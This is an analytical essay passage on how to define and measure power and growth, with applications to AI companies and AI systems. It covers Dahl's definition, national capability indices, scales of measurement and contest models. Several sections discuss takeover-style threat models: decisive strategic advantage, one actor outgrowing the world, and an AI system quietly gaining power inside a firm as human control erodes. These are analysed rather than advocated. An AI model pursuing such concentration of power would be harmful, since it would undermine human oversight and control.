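An agent alone on an island could have high POWER and plenty of empowerment. Sociologists and political scientists usually use "power" to mean something that requires at least two people. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the chance of carrying out one's own will even when others resist.

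In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as a relation between people: one person has power over another if the first can make the second act differently from how they would have acted anyway. He measured power as the difference between two probabilities. If a minister would drop a bill with a probability of 80% if a company lobbied against it and 30% if it did not, the company's power over the minister on this bill is 0.5.

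This number cannot exceed 1, and it applies to a particular person and a particular subject. Dahl ranked US senators separately for their power over foreign policy and over taxes, since a senator who dominates one may be unimportant in the other. By his definition, a curve labelled "the power of OpenAI" would be incomplete without stating over whom and on which subject. An actor that already gets its way with one government can grow more powerful only by influencing other people or other decisions, and both are limited in number.

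*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, a 1964 comparison of formal definitions by the political scientist William Riker, sets Dahl's idea beside one from James March. March defines power as the ability to restrict what can happen, which covers a committee chair who quietly removes eight of ten proposals before anybody votes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a similar point in a well-known objection to Dahl, arguing that studies of open decisions miss the power to keep an issue off the agenda. Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they never object. The website Social Theory Applied describes the resulting debate as one between one-, two- and three-dimensional views of power.

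Dahl's definition arguably still applies, because someone who changes what I want has got me to do something I wouldn't otherwise have done. But this kind of power is much harder to measure, because the researcher has to know what I would have wanted if the powerful actor had never existed. Visible influence can even fall as this kind of power rises. A company that once fought ten bills a year may fight none after legislators stop proposing them, and a count of its lobbying victories would then fall to zero.

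AI companies could have several of these kinds of power. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal suggests that they might cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over taxes or content moderation. If the states gave way, that would be power in Dahl's sense. He also expects that companies could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt government regulation, which is closer to agenda control. No published series tracks either over time.

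### A lead that nobody can resist

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a very different idea in 2014, the "decisive strategic advantage". As Forethought quotes him, an actor has one if its technological and other advantages are sufficient for "complete world domination". An actor either has this kind of power or lacks it, so the power has no growth rate and is neither exponential nor superexponential. The advantages behind it do grow, though, and a forecaster can try to estimate when they will be large enough.

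Nobody can check where the threshold lies without crossing it. This uncertainty matters less when growth is fast. If an actor's advantages triple every year, misjudging the threshold by a factor of ten shifts the forecast date by about 25 months, compared with 78 years at 3% annual growth.

The threshold also depends on what everyone else can do together. Forethought considers whether a country could gain a decisive advantage by outgrowing the others, without using force. In its simplest model, bigger economies grow faster and countries don't trade, so the largest country eventually outgrows the rest, even if it starts with less than half of world output. If countries can trade, a country with less than half fails, because the others can trade with each other and form a larger economy. A country with more than half can still succeed by refusing to trade with them. As with the shareholders,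 going from 49% to 51% changes more than going from 1% to 49%. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but it calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

### What political scientists learned from measuring states

Researchers who study war have been trying to measure the power of states since the 1960s, and unlike AI forecasters, they have a long record of who won past wars. Their standard measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It appears in Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set covering 1816 to 2022 with six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

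A state's score is the average of its shares of the world total for each of the six components that year. A state with 30% of the world's steel production and 6% of each of the other five components scores 0.1. According to *Correlates of War National Military Capabilities Data*, a manual page for the software package peacesciencer, a state with a score of 1 would have all of the world's population, armies and steel industry. The United States had the highest score on record in 1945.

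Because the score averages only six components, an error in one can change it substantially. A typing error in an early version of the data gave Russia about 15 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million, which roughly doubled its score, from 0.05 to 0.11. Correlates of War also warns that each component has quirks that make the raw figures difficult to compare over time.

The political scientist Michael Beckley makes a more basic criticism in *The Power of Nations*, arguing that gross measures such as population and GDP are misleading because they leave out liabilities. A large, poor country produces a lot, but it uses most of that output to feed, govern and protect its own people. It can spend only the remainder on getting its way abroad. In the nineteenth century, China had one of the largest economies in the world but still lost wars to Britain.

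Nobody has a full balance sheet for every country over two centuries, so Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head as a shortcut. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous one gets a quarter of the score. He found that this measure predicted the winners of past wars and disputes more often than GDP or CINC did.

Beckley's formula multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which is the same as dividing GDP squared by population. If the population stays constant and GDP grows 10% a year, the score grows 21% a year and doubles in half the time GDP takes. Two analysts, one using GDP and the other Beckley's formula, could therefore agree that a country's power was growing exponentially but disagree by a factor of two about how fast.

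*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tested the usual way of comparing two states, which is to divide one state's capability score by the sum of both. This ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. The paper then used machine learning to find the combination of the same underlying data that best predicted the outcomes. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score predicted them an order of magnitude better than the ratio did.

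Carroll and Kenkel also replaced the old ratio with the new score in 18 earlier studies that had used the ratio as a control. The studies' models usually fitted better, including on data not used to fit them. In a separate replication, using the new score overturned an earlier study's conclusion about when conflict is most likely. Much of the standard measure's weakness therefore lay in its formula, since the new score performed far better with the same data.

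This method is hard to apply to AI companies. A learning algorithm needs many past contests with known results, and no such record exists for contests between AI companies or between companies and governments. The DOE score also describes a pair of states, so a state has a different score against each opponent and no single growth curve. Dispute outcomes are an incomplete test of power because the data omit cases where a state gives in before a dispute begins. Agenda control causes the same problem in Dahl's field.

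### A company that its government can shut down

In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate other companies, even while the American military was using its Claude model to support operations in Iran.

American AI companies look far stronger than the government agencies that deal with them if power is measured by resources. Segal contrasts more than $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. But the government can restrict what a company sells or, in the extreme case, close it, so money helps only with goals the government will tolerate. Suppose the government would block half of a company's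 possible goals, and the company had a 90% chance of achieving each of the others. Its average chance of success would be 45%, and tripling its revenue couldn't raise that above 50% unless the money also changed what the government would block.

A government that depends on a company's models loses something by punishing the company, so each has some power over the other in Dahl's sense. How much power each has depends on the country. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China, so a Chinese company would probably have less power than an American one with the same revenue.

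### A company with enormous bills to pay

AI companies often sign contracts to buy computing power years in advance. Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion a year agrees to pay $20 billion a year for five years. Counting the contract as a resource adds $100 billion of computing power to the company's strength. But the company also owes $100 billion, so by Beckley's approach its net resources hardly change when it signs.

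The value of the contract depends on the company's future revenue. If revenue triples, the yearly payment falls to a third of revenue, and the company has secured computing power that its rivals may be unable to buy. If revenue stays flat, the payment takes all of it. If the supplier borrowed to build the data centers, the company has also gained some power over the supplier.

Subtracting debts can also change the apparent kind of growth. If a company has $110 billion of assets that grow 10% a year and a constant $100 billion of debt, its net resources rise from $10 billion to $21 billion, $33 billion and $46 billion over three years. The annual growth rate of net resources falls from 110% to 58% to 40%, even though the assets grow exponentially throughout.

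### An AI system that owns nothing

Suppose an AI system sets a firm's prices, hires its contractors and writes most of its software. It has no bank account and can't own shares, so its power measured by resources is zero. Its empowerment is large because its actions can lead the firm to many different futures. To estimate its POWER, we would need to know what would happen if it had goals its owners disliked. If they would notice and switch it off, its POWER is small, however much work it does.

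Under Dahl's test, if the firm does exactly what its owners would have chosen anyway, only faster, the system is a tool and the power belongs to the owners. If the firm's decisions would change when the system's goals changed, some of the power belongs to the system. Human approval doesn't settle who holds the power, because a manager who chooses among three plans that the system wrote may have lost control of the agenda. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite the worry that human control can erode through many transfers that each seem unremarkable. These transfers need not affect the firm's revenue, and any revenue they add will be recorded as the firm's.

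### Tests for a usable proxy

These cases suggest that a measurable stand-in for power should track the ability to get outcomes, belong to a named actor, be available often, and have a scale that isn't arbitrary. The measures in this section meet these four tests unevenly.

| Measure | Tracks outcomes? | Named actor? | Available how often? | Non-arbitrary scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | Weakly | Yes, a state | Yearly, up to 2022 | Partly: shares are meaningful, equal weights are a convention |
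| GDP × GDP per head | Better than CINC | Yes, a state | At least yearly | No: the unit is dollars squared per person |
| DOE score | Much better than the CINC ratio | A pair of states | Yearly | Yes: a probability |
| POWER | By definition | Yes | Only in model worlds | No: depends on how rewards are set |
| Empowerment | Influence, but not goals | Yes | Only in model worlds | Yes: bits |

The most important test of a measure is whether it tracks outcomes, but this test is less strict for growth than for size. If revenue overstates a company's power by the same factor of five every year, the growth rate is still correct. If each dollar buys 20% more influence every year, revenue understates the growth rate, but exponential growth in revenue still means exponential growth in power. The error is serious when the influence each dollar buys starts to change at a different rate partway through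 the record, because power can then accelerate while revenue grows steadily, or the reverse. A new law that lets a government take over AI companies could suddenly cause such a change.

A proxy for power needs a named actor, because an accurate number is of little help if nobody knows whose power it measures. For example, a figure for the data center that SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses could be counted toward either company's power. The power of an AI system inside a firm is even harder to measure, because nearly all the available figures describe the firm.

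Frequent measurements matter because detecting a rise in the growth rate requires comparing several growth rates, each calculated from two measurements. A yearly series that began in 2023 would give only three growth rates by the end of 2026. The current CINC data end in 2022, so even if the index included computing power, it would cover almost none of the period since ChatGPT appeared.

The scale matters because a growth rate is a ratio, and a ratio is meaningful only if the scale has a meaningful zero and unit. POWER doesn't meet this condition. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent with two options has 33% more POWER than an agent with one (2/3 against 1/2). Adding 1 to every reward changes nothing about what either agent can do or would prefer, but it changes the figures to 5/3 and 3/2, which reduces the advantage to 11%.

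## How the choice of scale changes the answer

A change of scale can alter whether growth counts as exponential. For example, adding 1 to every reward changes the ratio between two agents' rewards, but not which agent is ahead.

### What each kind of scale allows

In the 1930s, a committee of British scientists debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, but never agreed. The psychologist Stevens (1946) concluded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that the members were arguing about what "measurement" means. He sorted scales by how much people can change the numbers without losing information.

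An ordinal scale records only order. Geologists rank minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, but the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 6 to 7, and any other increasing numbers would record the same order. An interval scale records order and has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, the rise from 20 to 30 degrees equals the rise from 30 to 40, but the zero is set by convention, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so one amount can be twice another. Money, length and numbers of chips all have ratio scales.

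Stevens offered a quick test. If adding a constant to every value loses no information, the scale isn't a ratio scale. If squaring every value loses no information either, it isn't even an interval scale.

Suppose we know only that an actor has more power each year than the year before. We could label four successive years 1, 2, 3, 4 (linear growth), 1, 2, 4, 8 (exponential) or 1, 2, 8, 64 (superexponential). All three sets of labels record the same ranking, so no one growth class is correct. Narens and Mausfeld (1992) recount that Stevens called a relationship meaningless if it changes with the scale.

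An interval scale is better, but it still can't settle whether growth is exponential or superexponential, because the growth rate depends on where someone chose to put the zero. A measure that reads 10, 20, 40 and 80 in successive years seems to grow exponentially. If we move its zero so that it reads 110, 120, 140 and 180, the yearly growth is 9%, then 17%, then 29%, which looks superexponential. The yearly gains are 10, 20 and 40 on both versions, so we can still say that the gains double each year.

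### The fixed-exponent rule

Dollars and chips have true zeros, so it is a matter of fact whether a company's revenue or computing power grows exponentially. The difficulty is in getting from the resource to power. Suppose that power P depends on a resource R like this, with *c* and *b* positive constants:

P = cR^b

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log P = log c + b log R

The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm over time, and log *c* is constant, so the growth rate of power is *b* times the growth rate of the resource. Power therefore grows exponentially or superexponentially whenever the resource does. With *b* at 1/2, for example, a resource that grows 3-fold, 5-fold and 8-fold in successive years makes power grow 1.7-fold, 2.2-fold and 2.8-fold, so growth is superexponential on both scales. Beckley's measure of national power has the same form, with an exponent of 2 when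 population is constant.

No other continuous relationship has this property. When a resource grows exponentially, log R rises in a straight line over time. For power to grow exponentially too, log P must also rise in a straight line, so log P must be a linear function of log R, which is the formula above. A resource's classification therefore carries over to power only if every doubling of the resource multiplies power by the same factor, 2^b.

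If the factor changes, the classification can change too. Suppose the first doubling of a company's computing power adds 20% to its power, the next adds 40% and the one after that 60%. If computing power doubles every year, the company's power then grows superexponentially. If each doubling instead adds a smaller percentage than the last, power can grow steadily, or its growth can slow, while the resource's growth accelerates. Votes depart far from the rule, as in the earlier example of the three shareholders.

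Psychologists argued over the same problem in measuring sensation. *Measurement in Science* explains that Gustav Fechner, in 1860, assumed that every just noticeable difference between two sounds is an equal step in sensation, which makes sensation proportional to the logarithm of the stimulus. In *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (1958), Stevens reported that for loudness, brightness and heaviness, equal ratios of the physical stimulus produce equal ratios of sensation, which is the fixed-exponent rule. If the physical intensity of a sound doubles every second, its loudness grows linearly according to Fechner and exponentially according to Stevens. Measuring the intensity more accurately could not have settled the disagreement, because it was about what counts as an equal step in sensation.

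Stevens also listed the less familiar logarithmic interval scale, whose values can all be raised to the same power and remain equally valid measurements. By the rule above, such a scale can distinguish exponential from superexponential growth, but it does not give a definite growth rate.

### One resource on three scales

The table follows a resource that quadruples every year, such as a number of on-off switches. The third column shows the result of the fixed-exponent rule with *b* = 1/2, the fourth shows how many times the resource has doubled, and the last shows how many on-off patterns are possible with that many switches.

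| Year | Resource R | Square root of R | Doublings so far, log₂ R | Patterns, 2^R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 6 | 18 billion billion |
| Growth class | Exponential | Exponential | Linear | Superexponential |

Every column describes the same switches, but taking the logarithm moved the growth down a class, and using the resource as an exponent moved it up a class.

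A resource that is accelerating can seem to slow down in the same way. The rising path in the first section's table went from 3 to 15 to 120. The natural logarithms of those numbers are 1.10, 2.71 and 4.79, so on a logarithmic measure, power grows 2.5-fold in the first step and 1.8-fold in the second.

### Chess ratings and the odds of winning

Chess is a real example of this. The difference between the Elo ratings of two players or programs predicts who will win. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1.

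Suppose a program gains 100 points a year and starts level with an opponent who never improves. Ignoring draws, the record looks like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

AI's chess rating rises in a straight line, while its odds of winning grow exponentially, by 78% a year, and its chance of winning flattens out just below 100%. Ord notes that some papers contrast chess, where AI has improved "only linearly", with faster-moving fields. Those papers could have reported exponential progress from the same games by using odds instead of ratings.

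*What is a Ratio Scale?*, a note on test theory, generalizes the trick by showing that exponentiating any interval scale produces a ratio scale. It concludes that the distinction between the two has no mathematical importance. That may be true for fitting test data, but the distinction matters a lot here, because exponentiating turns any steady gain into exponential growth. A forecaster who finds a straight line on an interval scale therefore needs some further reason to prefer the exponential version.

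### Singularities survive more changes of scale

Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is less sensitive to the choice of scale. Ord calls two measures similar if whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. A measure and its logarithm are similar in this sense, and if one becomes infinite on some date, the other does so on the same date.

Suppose A = 1/(1 − *t*), with *t* in years, and B is the natural logarithm of A. After 0.9 years, A is 10 and B is 2.3. After 0.999 years, A is 1,000 and B is 6.9. B grows much more slowly than A, but both grow without limit as *t* approaches 1.

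A quantity can grow superexponentially even if its logarithm does not. If A grows as e^(t²), its growth is superexponential, but its logarithm is *t*², which grows more slowly than any exponential. The logarithm can mislead even for 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at the end of the year. The growth rate of 1/(1 − *t*) rises all year, but the growth rate of its logarithm falls for the first seven and a half months before rising. Six months before the singularity, someone using the logarithm would therefore report a slowdown.

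Ord's result has limited use for interpreting data, since no finite record can confirm a singularity. But it makes his proposal to track generation times more attractive, because everyone measures time on the same ratio scale. Regulators could track whether generation times were shrinking without first agreeing on how to measure capability.

Two measures are not similar if only one of them has a ceiling. Ord gives the example of effective compute. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. An AI with unlimited effective compute might solve every such task and still do worse than people on tasks where there is no clear way to score the answers.

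### Coordinate singularities

An infinity can also come from the scale alone. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, terms in the equations become infinite at the event horizon, the black hole's outer boundary. Physicists needed decades to establish that this infinity, which they call a coordinate singularity, comes from the coordinates and that nothing infinite happens there.

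Ord gives an AI version. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose a system performs one task an hour and its accuracy improves by two percentage points a year:

| Year | Accuracy | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 hours |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 25 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

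The time between failures grows by 25%, 33%, 50% and 100% in successive years and then becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and the fitted formula would correctly predict the date when the time becomes infinite. But on that date the system only stops making mistakes on this kind of task.

Ord thinks the time horizon of AI systems behaves rather like this. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the sort of computer work in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems. A time horizon that becomes infinite is therefore not absurd in itself, which weakens one complaint about *AI 2027*'s old timeline model. That point doesn't answer titotal's objection that the choice of curve needs a reason.

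### The case that capability has no good scale

Everything so far assumes that we have a meaningful scale for AI capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody has one. Drawing a conclusion about growth from test scores requires connecting the scores to what the test measures, and what it measures to what people care about. If either connection is only approximate, we can still say which of two systems is probably better, but to say how much better, we need both to be almost exact.

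Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do not provide a suitable scale for measuring growth. If a benchmark has ten questions at each of five levels of difficulty and fifty at a sixth, a system that masters one level a year scores 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and then 100%. The jump in the last year comes entirely from how many questions the designer wrote for each level. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka Vaintrob, 2026) makes the same point about FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems, which could reflect a broad advance or a single new skill that all 60 needed. Telling which requires looking at the problems themselves.

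The odds of winning have a true zero and a meaningful unit, so Elo passes the first step. Lewis objects that most of life isn't a contest. A model that wins a programming competition 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it a thousand times better at programming. The odds also depend on how small a difference the contest can detect. If Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, an employer who can spot differences of 1% will nearly always hire her, while an employer who can spot only differences of 50% will hire her slightly more than half the time. Alice's lead in "hiring Elo" is large in the first case and small in the second, even though her productivity and Bob's are the same in both.

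The Epoch Capabilities Index is much like IQ. Its zero and unit are conventions, so a percentage increase in the index is meaningless. Epoch AI once scored the model GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150. The index gets its equal steps by assuming that an S-shaped curve links a model's capability to its score on each benchmark. Lewis concedes that using another reasonable curve would hardly change the broad picture. The weak point is the assumption that the same shape fits every benchmark, from chess puzzles to science questions. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

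Some measures of AI are precise numbers, such as a model's error in predicting the next word of a text. Lewis compares them to reaction time and vocabulary in people. Someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever, and going from 2,000 words to 3,000 is a bigger step in learning a language than going from 30,000 to 31,000.

Time horizons look more promising, because human working time has a true zero and matters in practice. But the horizon doubles with roughly every six additional percentage points of test tasks solved, so the same results are close to linear as a score and exponential as a horizon. Lewis suspects that the exponential part comes from people, who need vastly more time as tasks get harder for them.

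He also argues that capability can't be proportional to the horizon, because the implication would be absurd. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so that single update would have been a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. Anything that more than doubles gains more than its whole previous total, and such a gain isn't absurd. OpenAI's revenue, for example, tripled in 2024, so it rose by twice the previous year's revenue. The argument does show that our everyday idea of capability isn't proportional to time horizon, but that idea may be wrong. Lewis allows that intuitions about ability could be logarithmic, like hearing. If they are, choosing between the two scales raises the dispute between Stevens and Fechner again.

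He also grants that we know a little more than the order. Capability is surely closer to being proportional to the Epoch index than to its 250th power, and people can often rank gaps, for example judging that the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland. Ranking gaps would be enough to tell whether this year's advance was bigger than last year's. But gains keep growing under both exponential and superexponential growth, so telling the two apart requires comparing ratios. Even the ranking of gaps is uncertain. Many people thought the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but by the statistical method behind the Epoch index, the second step may have been twice as large as the first.

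Temperature measurement once had the same problem, and its history offers some hope. Mercury and alcohol expand unevenly relative to each other, and *Measurement in Science* recounts the physicist Ernst Mach's argument that there is no fact about which expands uniformly until people choose a standard. Physicists eventually got a better scale by improving theory and instruments together. Lewis thinks the measurement of AI might improve in the same way, but he points out that thermometers differed only by small distortions, while different measures of AI produce curves with different basic shapes.

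### Anchoring the scale in natural units

One reply is to use only measures whose units mean something outside the test. Vaintrob trusts a graph's vertical axis more when it shows time horizons, the profits that AI agents earn, or how much faster people work with AI's help. Lewis settles on money as the least bad option. The amount customers will pay for a better model measures what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

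If a proxy has natural units, how the proxy itself is growing is a matter of fact. But natural units don't pick out a single scale. Accuracy and time between failures both have natural units, and in the table above accuracy rises in a straight line while time between failures goes to infinity.

Measurements in human working time also depend on whose time is counted. METR, the organization that measures time horizons, found that its own engineers did some tasks about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to establish how long the tasks take. By the fixed-exponent rule, this difference doesn't change the growth class. If experts are always ten times as fast, every horizon shrinks by the same factor and the growth rate stays the same. If their advantage grows with the length of the task, so that their time is a fixed power of everyone else's, the growth rate changes but an exponential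 stays exponential. The measured growth class can change if METR times short tasks with one kind of worker and long tasks with another, because the conversion between the two then changes partway up the scale.

Inferring power from a proxy is harder. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to about five over 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies found that AI made software engineers anywhere from 20% slower to 20% faster. He attaches many caveats to those results, and he thinks AI has transformed programming in ways that the horizon trend doesn't show. Either way, it would be rash to assume that each doubling of the horizon multiplies usefulness by the same factor. The same is true of dollars, and measuring a proxy in a natural unit doesn't tell us how power scales with it.

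### Asking only what survives a change of scale

The other reply is to drop growth rates and ask questions that have the same answer on every scale, such as whether any system can do a given task yet or which actor is ahead. If one company reaches a certain level in March and its rival reaches it in September, the rival is six months behind on any scale that keeps the levels in the same order. If the rival was a year behind at the previous level, it is catching up on all of those scales too. Vaintrob recommends using benchmarks this way. A reader of her post proposed another measure of the same kind, the percentage of people who do worse than the AI at a task that matters.

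Such questions still need a clear order, and sometimes there isn't one. In late 2025, Vaintrob noted, one of two Gemini 3 models did better on FrontierMath's easier problems and the other did better on its hardest. Which model was ahead depends on which problems matter more.

The choice of scale usually changes the date on which a system is predicted to cross a threshold, though it doesn't change the date of a crossing that has already happened. Suppose a score was 10 at the start of 2025 and 20 at the start of 2026, and the danger level is 80. A straight line through the two scores reaches 80 at the start of 2032 on an ordinary plot and at the start of 2028 on a logarithmic one, and the two scores alone don't show which forecast is better.

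Another of Vaintrob's readers asked why forecasters shouldn't choose whatever axis makes the past record straight and extend the line, regardless of what the units mean. This can work, and it needs no theory of capability. But relabelling the axis can straighten any record that always rises, so one straight line is no evidence that the axis is a good one. The method is more convincing if the same relabelling straightens several companies' records, or if results that came in after the axis was chosen also fall on the line.

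Dates and rankings may be enough for a regulator, who needs a law in force before systems cross some threshold, whatever the shape of the growth curve. They are less useful for judging a rivalry, because the value of a six-month lead depends on how fast the leader's power is growing.

Lewis advises replacing questions about general capability with narrower ones. To judge whether AI has become a serious threat to computer security, for example, he would look at the number of incidents, the number of newly reported software flaws and the price of insurance. These are counts and sums of money, so each has a definite growth class, though the classes may differ.

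## Absolute power and shares of power

Much of what people mean by power depends on how an actor compares with others. A company that doubles its lobbying budget may lose influence if its opponents triple theirs. The natural measure of this kind of power is a share, which is the actor's amount of a resource divided by the total for all actors. A CINC score, for example, is the average of six shares.

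A share can't exceed 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long. If an actor starts with 1% of a resource and doubles its share every year, it has 64% after six years and can't double it again. A forecaster who plots only the share will see growth slow down, even if the actor's holdings are still growing as fast as ever relative to its rivals'.

### From shares to odds

Converting a share into odds removes the ceiling. A share *s* has odds of *s*/(1 − *s*), which is the actor's quantity divided by everyone else's. A share of 50% gives odds of 1, 90% gives 9 and 99% gives 99, and there is no upper limit. If the actor's quantity A grows at a constant rate *g*, and everyone else's total B grows at a constant rate *h*, then

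A/B = (A₀/B₀) × e^((g − h)t)

The odds therefore grow exponentially, at a rate of *g* − *h*. The share grows at a rate of (*g* − *h*)(1 − *s*), which falls towards zero as the share approaches 1. In the table below, the actor's power triples every year while everyone else's grows by half, so its odds double every year.

| Year | Odds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4 to 99 | 3.9% |
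| 4 | 16 to 99 | 13.9% |
| 6 | 64 to 99 | 39.3% |
| 8 | 256 to 99 | 72.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91.2% |

The formula holds only if the rest of the world grows at one constant rate. If rivals grow at different rates, their combined growth rate rises even if each one grows exponentially, as with the mixed resources in an earlier example. The actor's odds against all of them together then rise more and more slowly, while its odds against any single rival stay exponential. Comparing two named actors at a time avoids this problem.

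Odds can also exaggerate growth in power. An actor that goes from 90% to 99% of a fixed total of resources multiplies its odds by 11 but has only 10% more resources. Whether its power has risen by 10% or elevenfold depends on how resources turn into outcomes.

### From resources to the chance of winning

Economists describe this link with a contest success function, which gives each contestant's chance of winning as a function of every contestant's effort. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derives two common versions from basic axioms. In one, the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the contestants' efforts, and in the other, on the difference between them.

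For two contestants with resources C₁ and C₂, the ratio form is

p₁/p₂ = (C₁/C₂)^m

where p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning and *m* sets how much an advantage in resources counts. With *m* at 1, the contest works like a raffle, and each side's chance equals its share of the tickets. A side with twice its opponent's resources wins 59% of the time if *m* is 1/2, 67% if it is 1 and 89% if it is 3. If both sides' resources grow at constant rates, the odds of winning grow exponentially, at *m* times the difference between the rates.

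The difference form is

p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

where *k* plays a similar role to *m*. Suppose two rivals have resources of 2 and 1, and both triple every year. In the ratio form with *m* at 1, the stronger side's chance stays at 67% forever. In the difference form with *k* at 1, its chance is 73% at the start, 95% after one year and 99.99% after two, because its lead grows from 1 to 3 to 9. Growing at the same rate as a rival therefore preserves the balance of power in one kind of contest and destroys it in the other.

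*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) traces this to which changes in effort leave each formula's result the same. Multiplying everyone's effort by the same number doesn't change the result in the ratio form, and adding the same amount to everyone's effort doesn't change it in the difference form above. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes another family of functions based on differences that can also be unaffected by multiplication.

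The better form depends on the contest. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, expects the ratio form to suit something like an open battlefield, where both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. In that form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything. The difference form leaves that side some chance, which makes more sense if the loser has places to hide or the winner gets tired and distracted.

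Researchers can rarely settle the choice with data. Jia and colleagues report that the leading versions are practically indistinguishable in real contests, and that researchers can seldom observe effort directly. Carroll and Kenkel found that the simple capability ratio predicts military disputes poorly. That ratio has the same formula as the ratio form with *m* at 1, so even the raffle version needs evidence before anyone applies it to AI companies.

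A contestant can also have an advantage that doesn't depend on its current effort. Yu (2025) gives axioms for contests with such head starts. Suppose a company has resources of 2, and a government has resources of 1 plus a head start worth 10, perhaps from its legal authority. If each side's chance of winning is its share of the total, as in a raffle, the company's chance is 2 in 13, or 15%. If both sides' resources triple every year and the head start stays at 10, the company's chance rises to 64% after four years, even though it still has two-thirds of the resources.

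### Why the largest country might outgrow the rest

Shares of world output are at the centre of an argument that Tom Davidson makes in Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. It rests on four premises:

1. If countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. An economy 8 times the size of another remains 8 times its size.
2. Once AI and robots can do all the work that people do, a country can invest its output in more labour, which produces more output. Growth then becomes superexponential.
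3. Each country's growth depends on its own output, so a larger country grows faster.
4. Growth eventually becomes very fast, with output doubling every couple of years or less.

If all four premises are true, the largest country ends up with nearly all of the world's output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly, which means many of them would reject the second premise.

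He illustrates the argument with hyperbolic growth. Each country's output follows

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. With *k* at 0.1 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the larger country pulls away like this:

| Year | Larger country | Growth rate | Smaller country | Growth rate | Ratio | Larger country's share |
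|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 6 | 86% |
| 4.5 | 20 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 11 | 92% |
| 4.9 | 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 51 | 98% |

Both countries follow the same growth path, with the smaller one five years behind. The formula gives the larger country infinite output at year five, when the smaller one has just reached 2, the larger one's starting output.

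A fixed delay between the leader and its rival is enough for the argument to hold, even if output never becomes infinite. Davidson considers a leading country with 50% more output than its rival. At today's growth rate of about 3%, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both countries later reach the stage where output doubles every two years, 14 years allows seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times as large as its rival's. The gap becomes this large only if growth becomes that fast. If growth sped up only to 10% a year, the leader's output would be just under four times as large.

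The lead would also shrink if growth slowed again. Davidson expects a leader that reaches the limits of technology to stop growing, which would let the others catch up. The leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of those resources and so keep its lead permanently.

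### Trade and self-sufficiency

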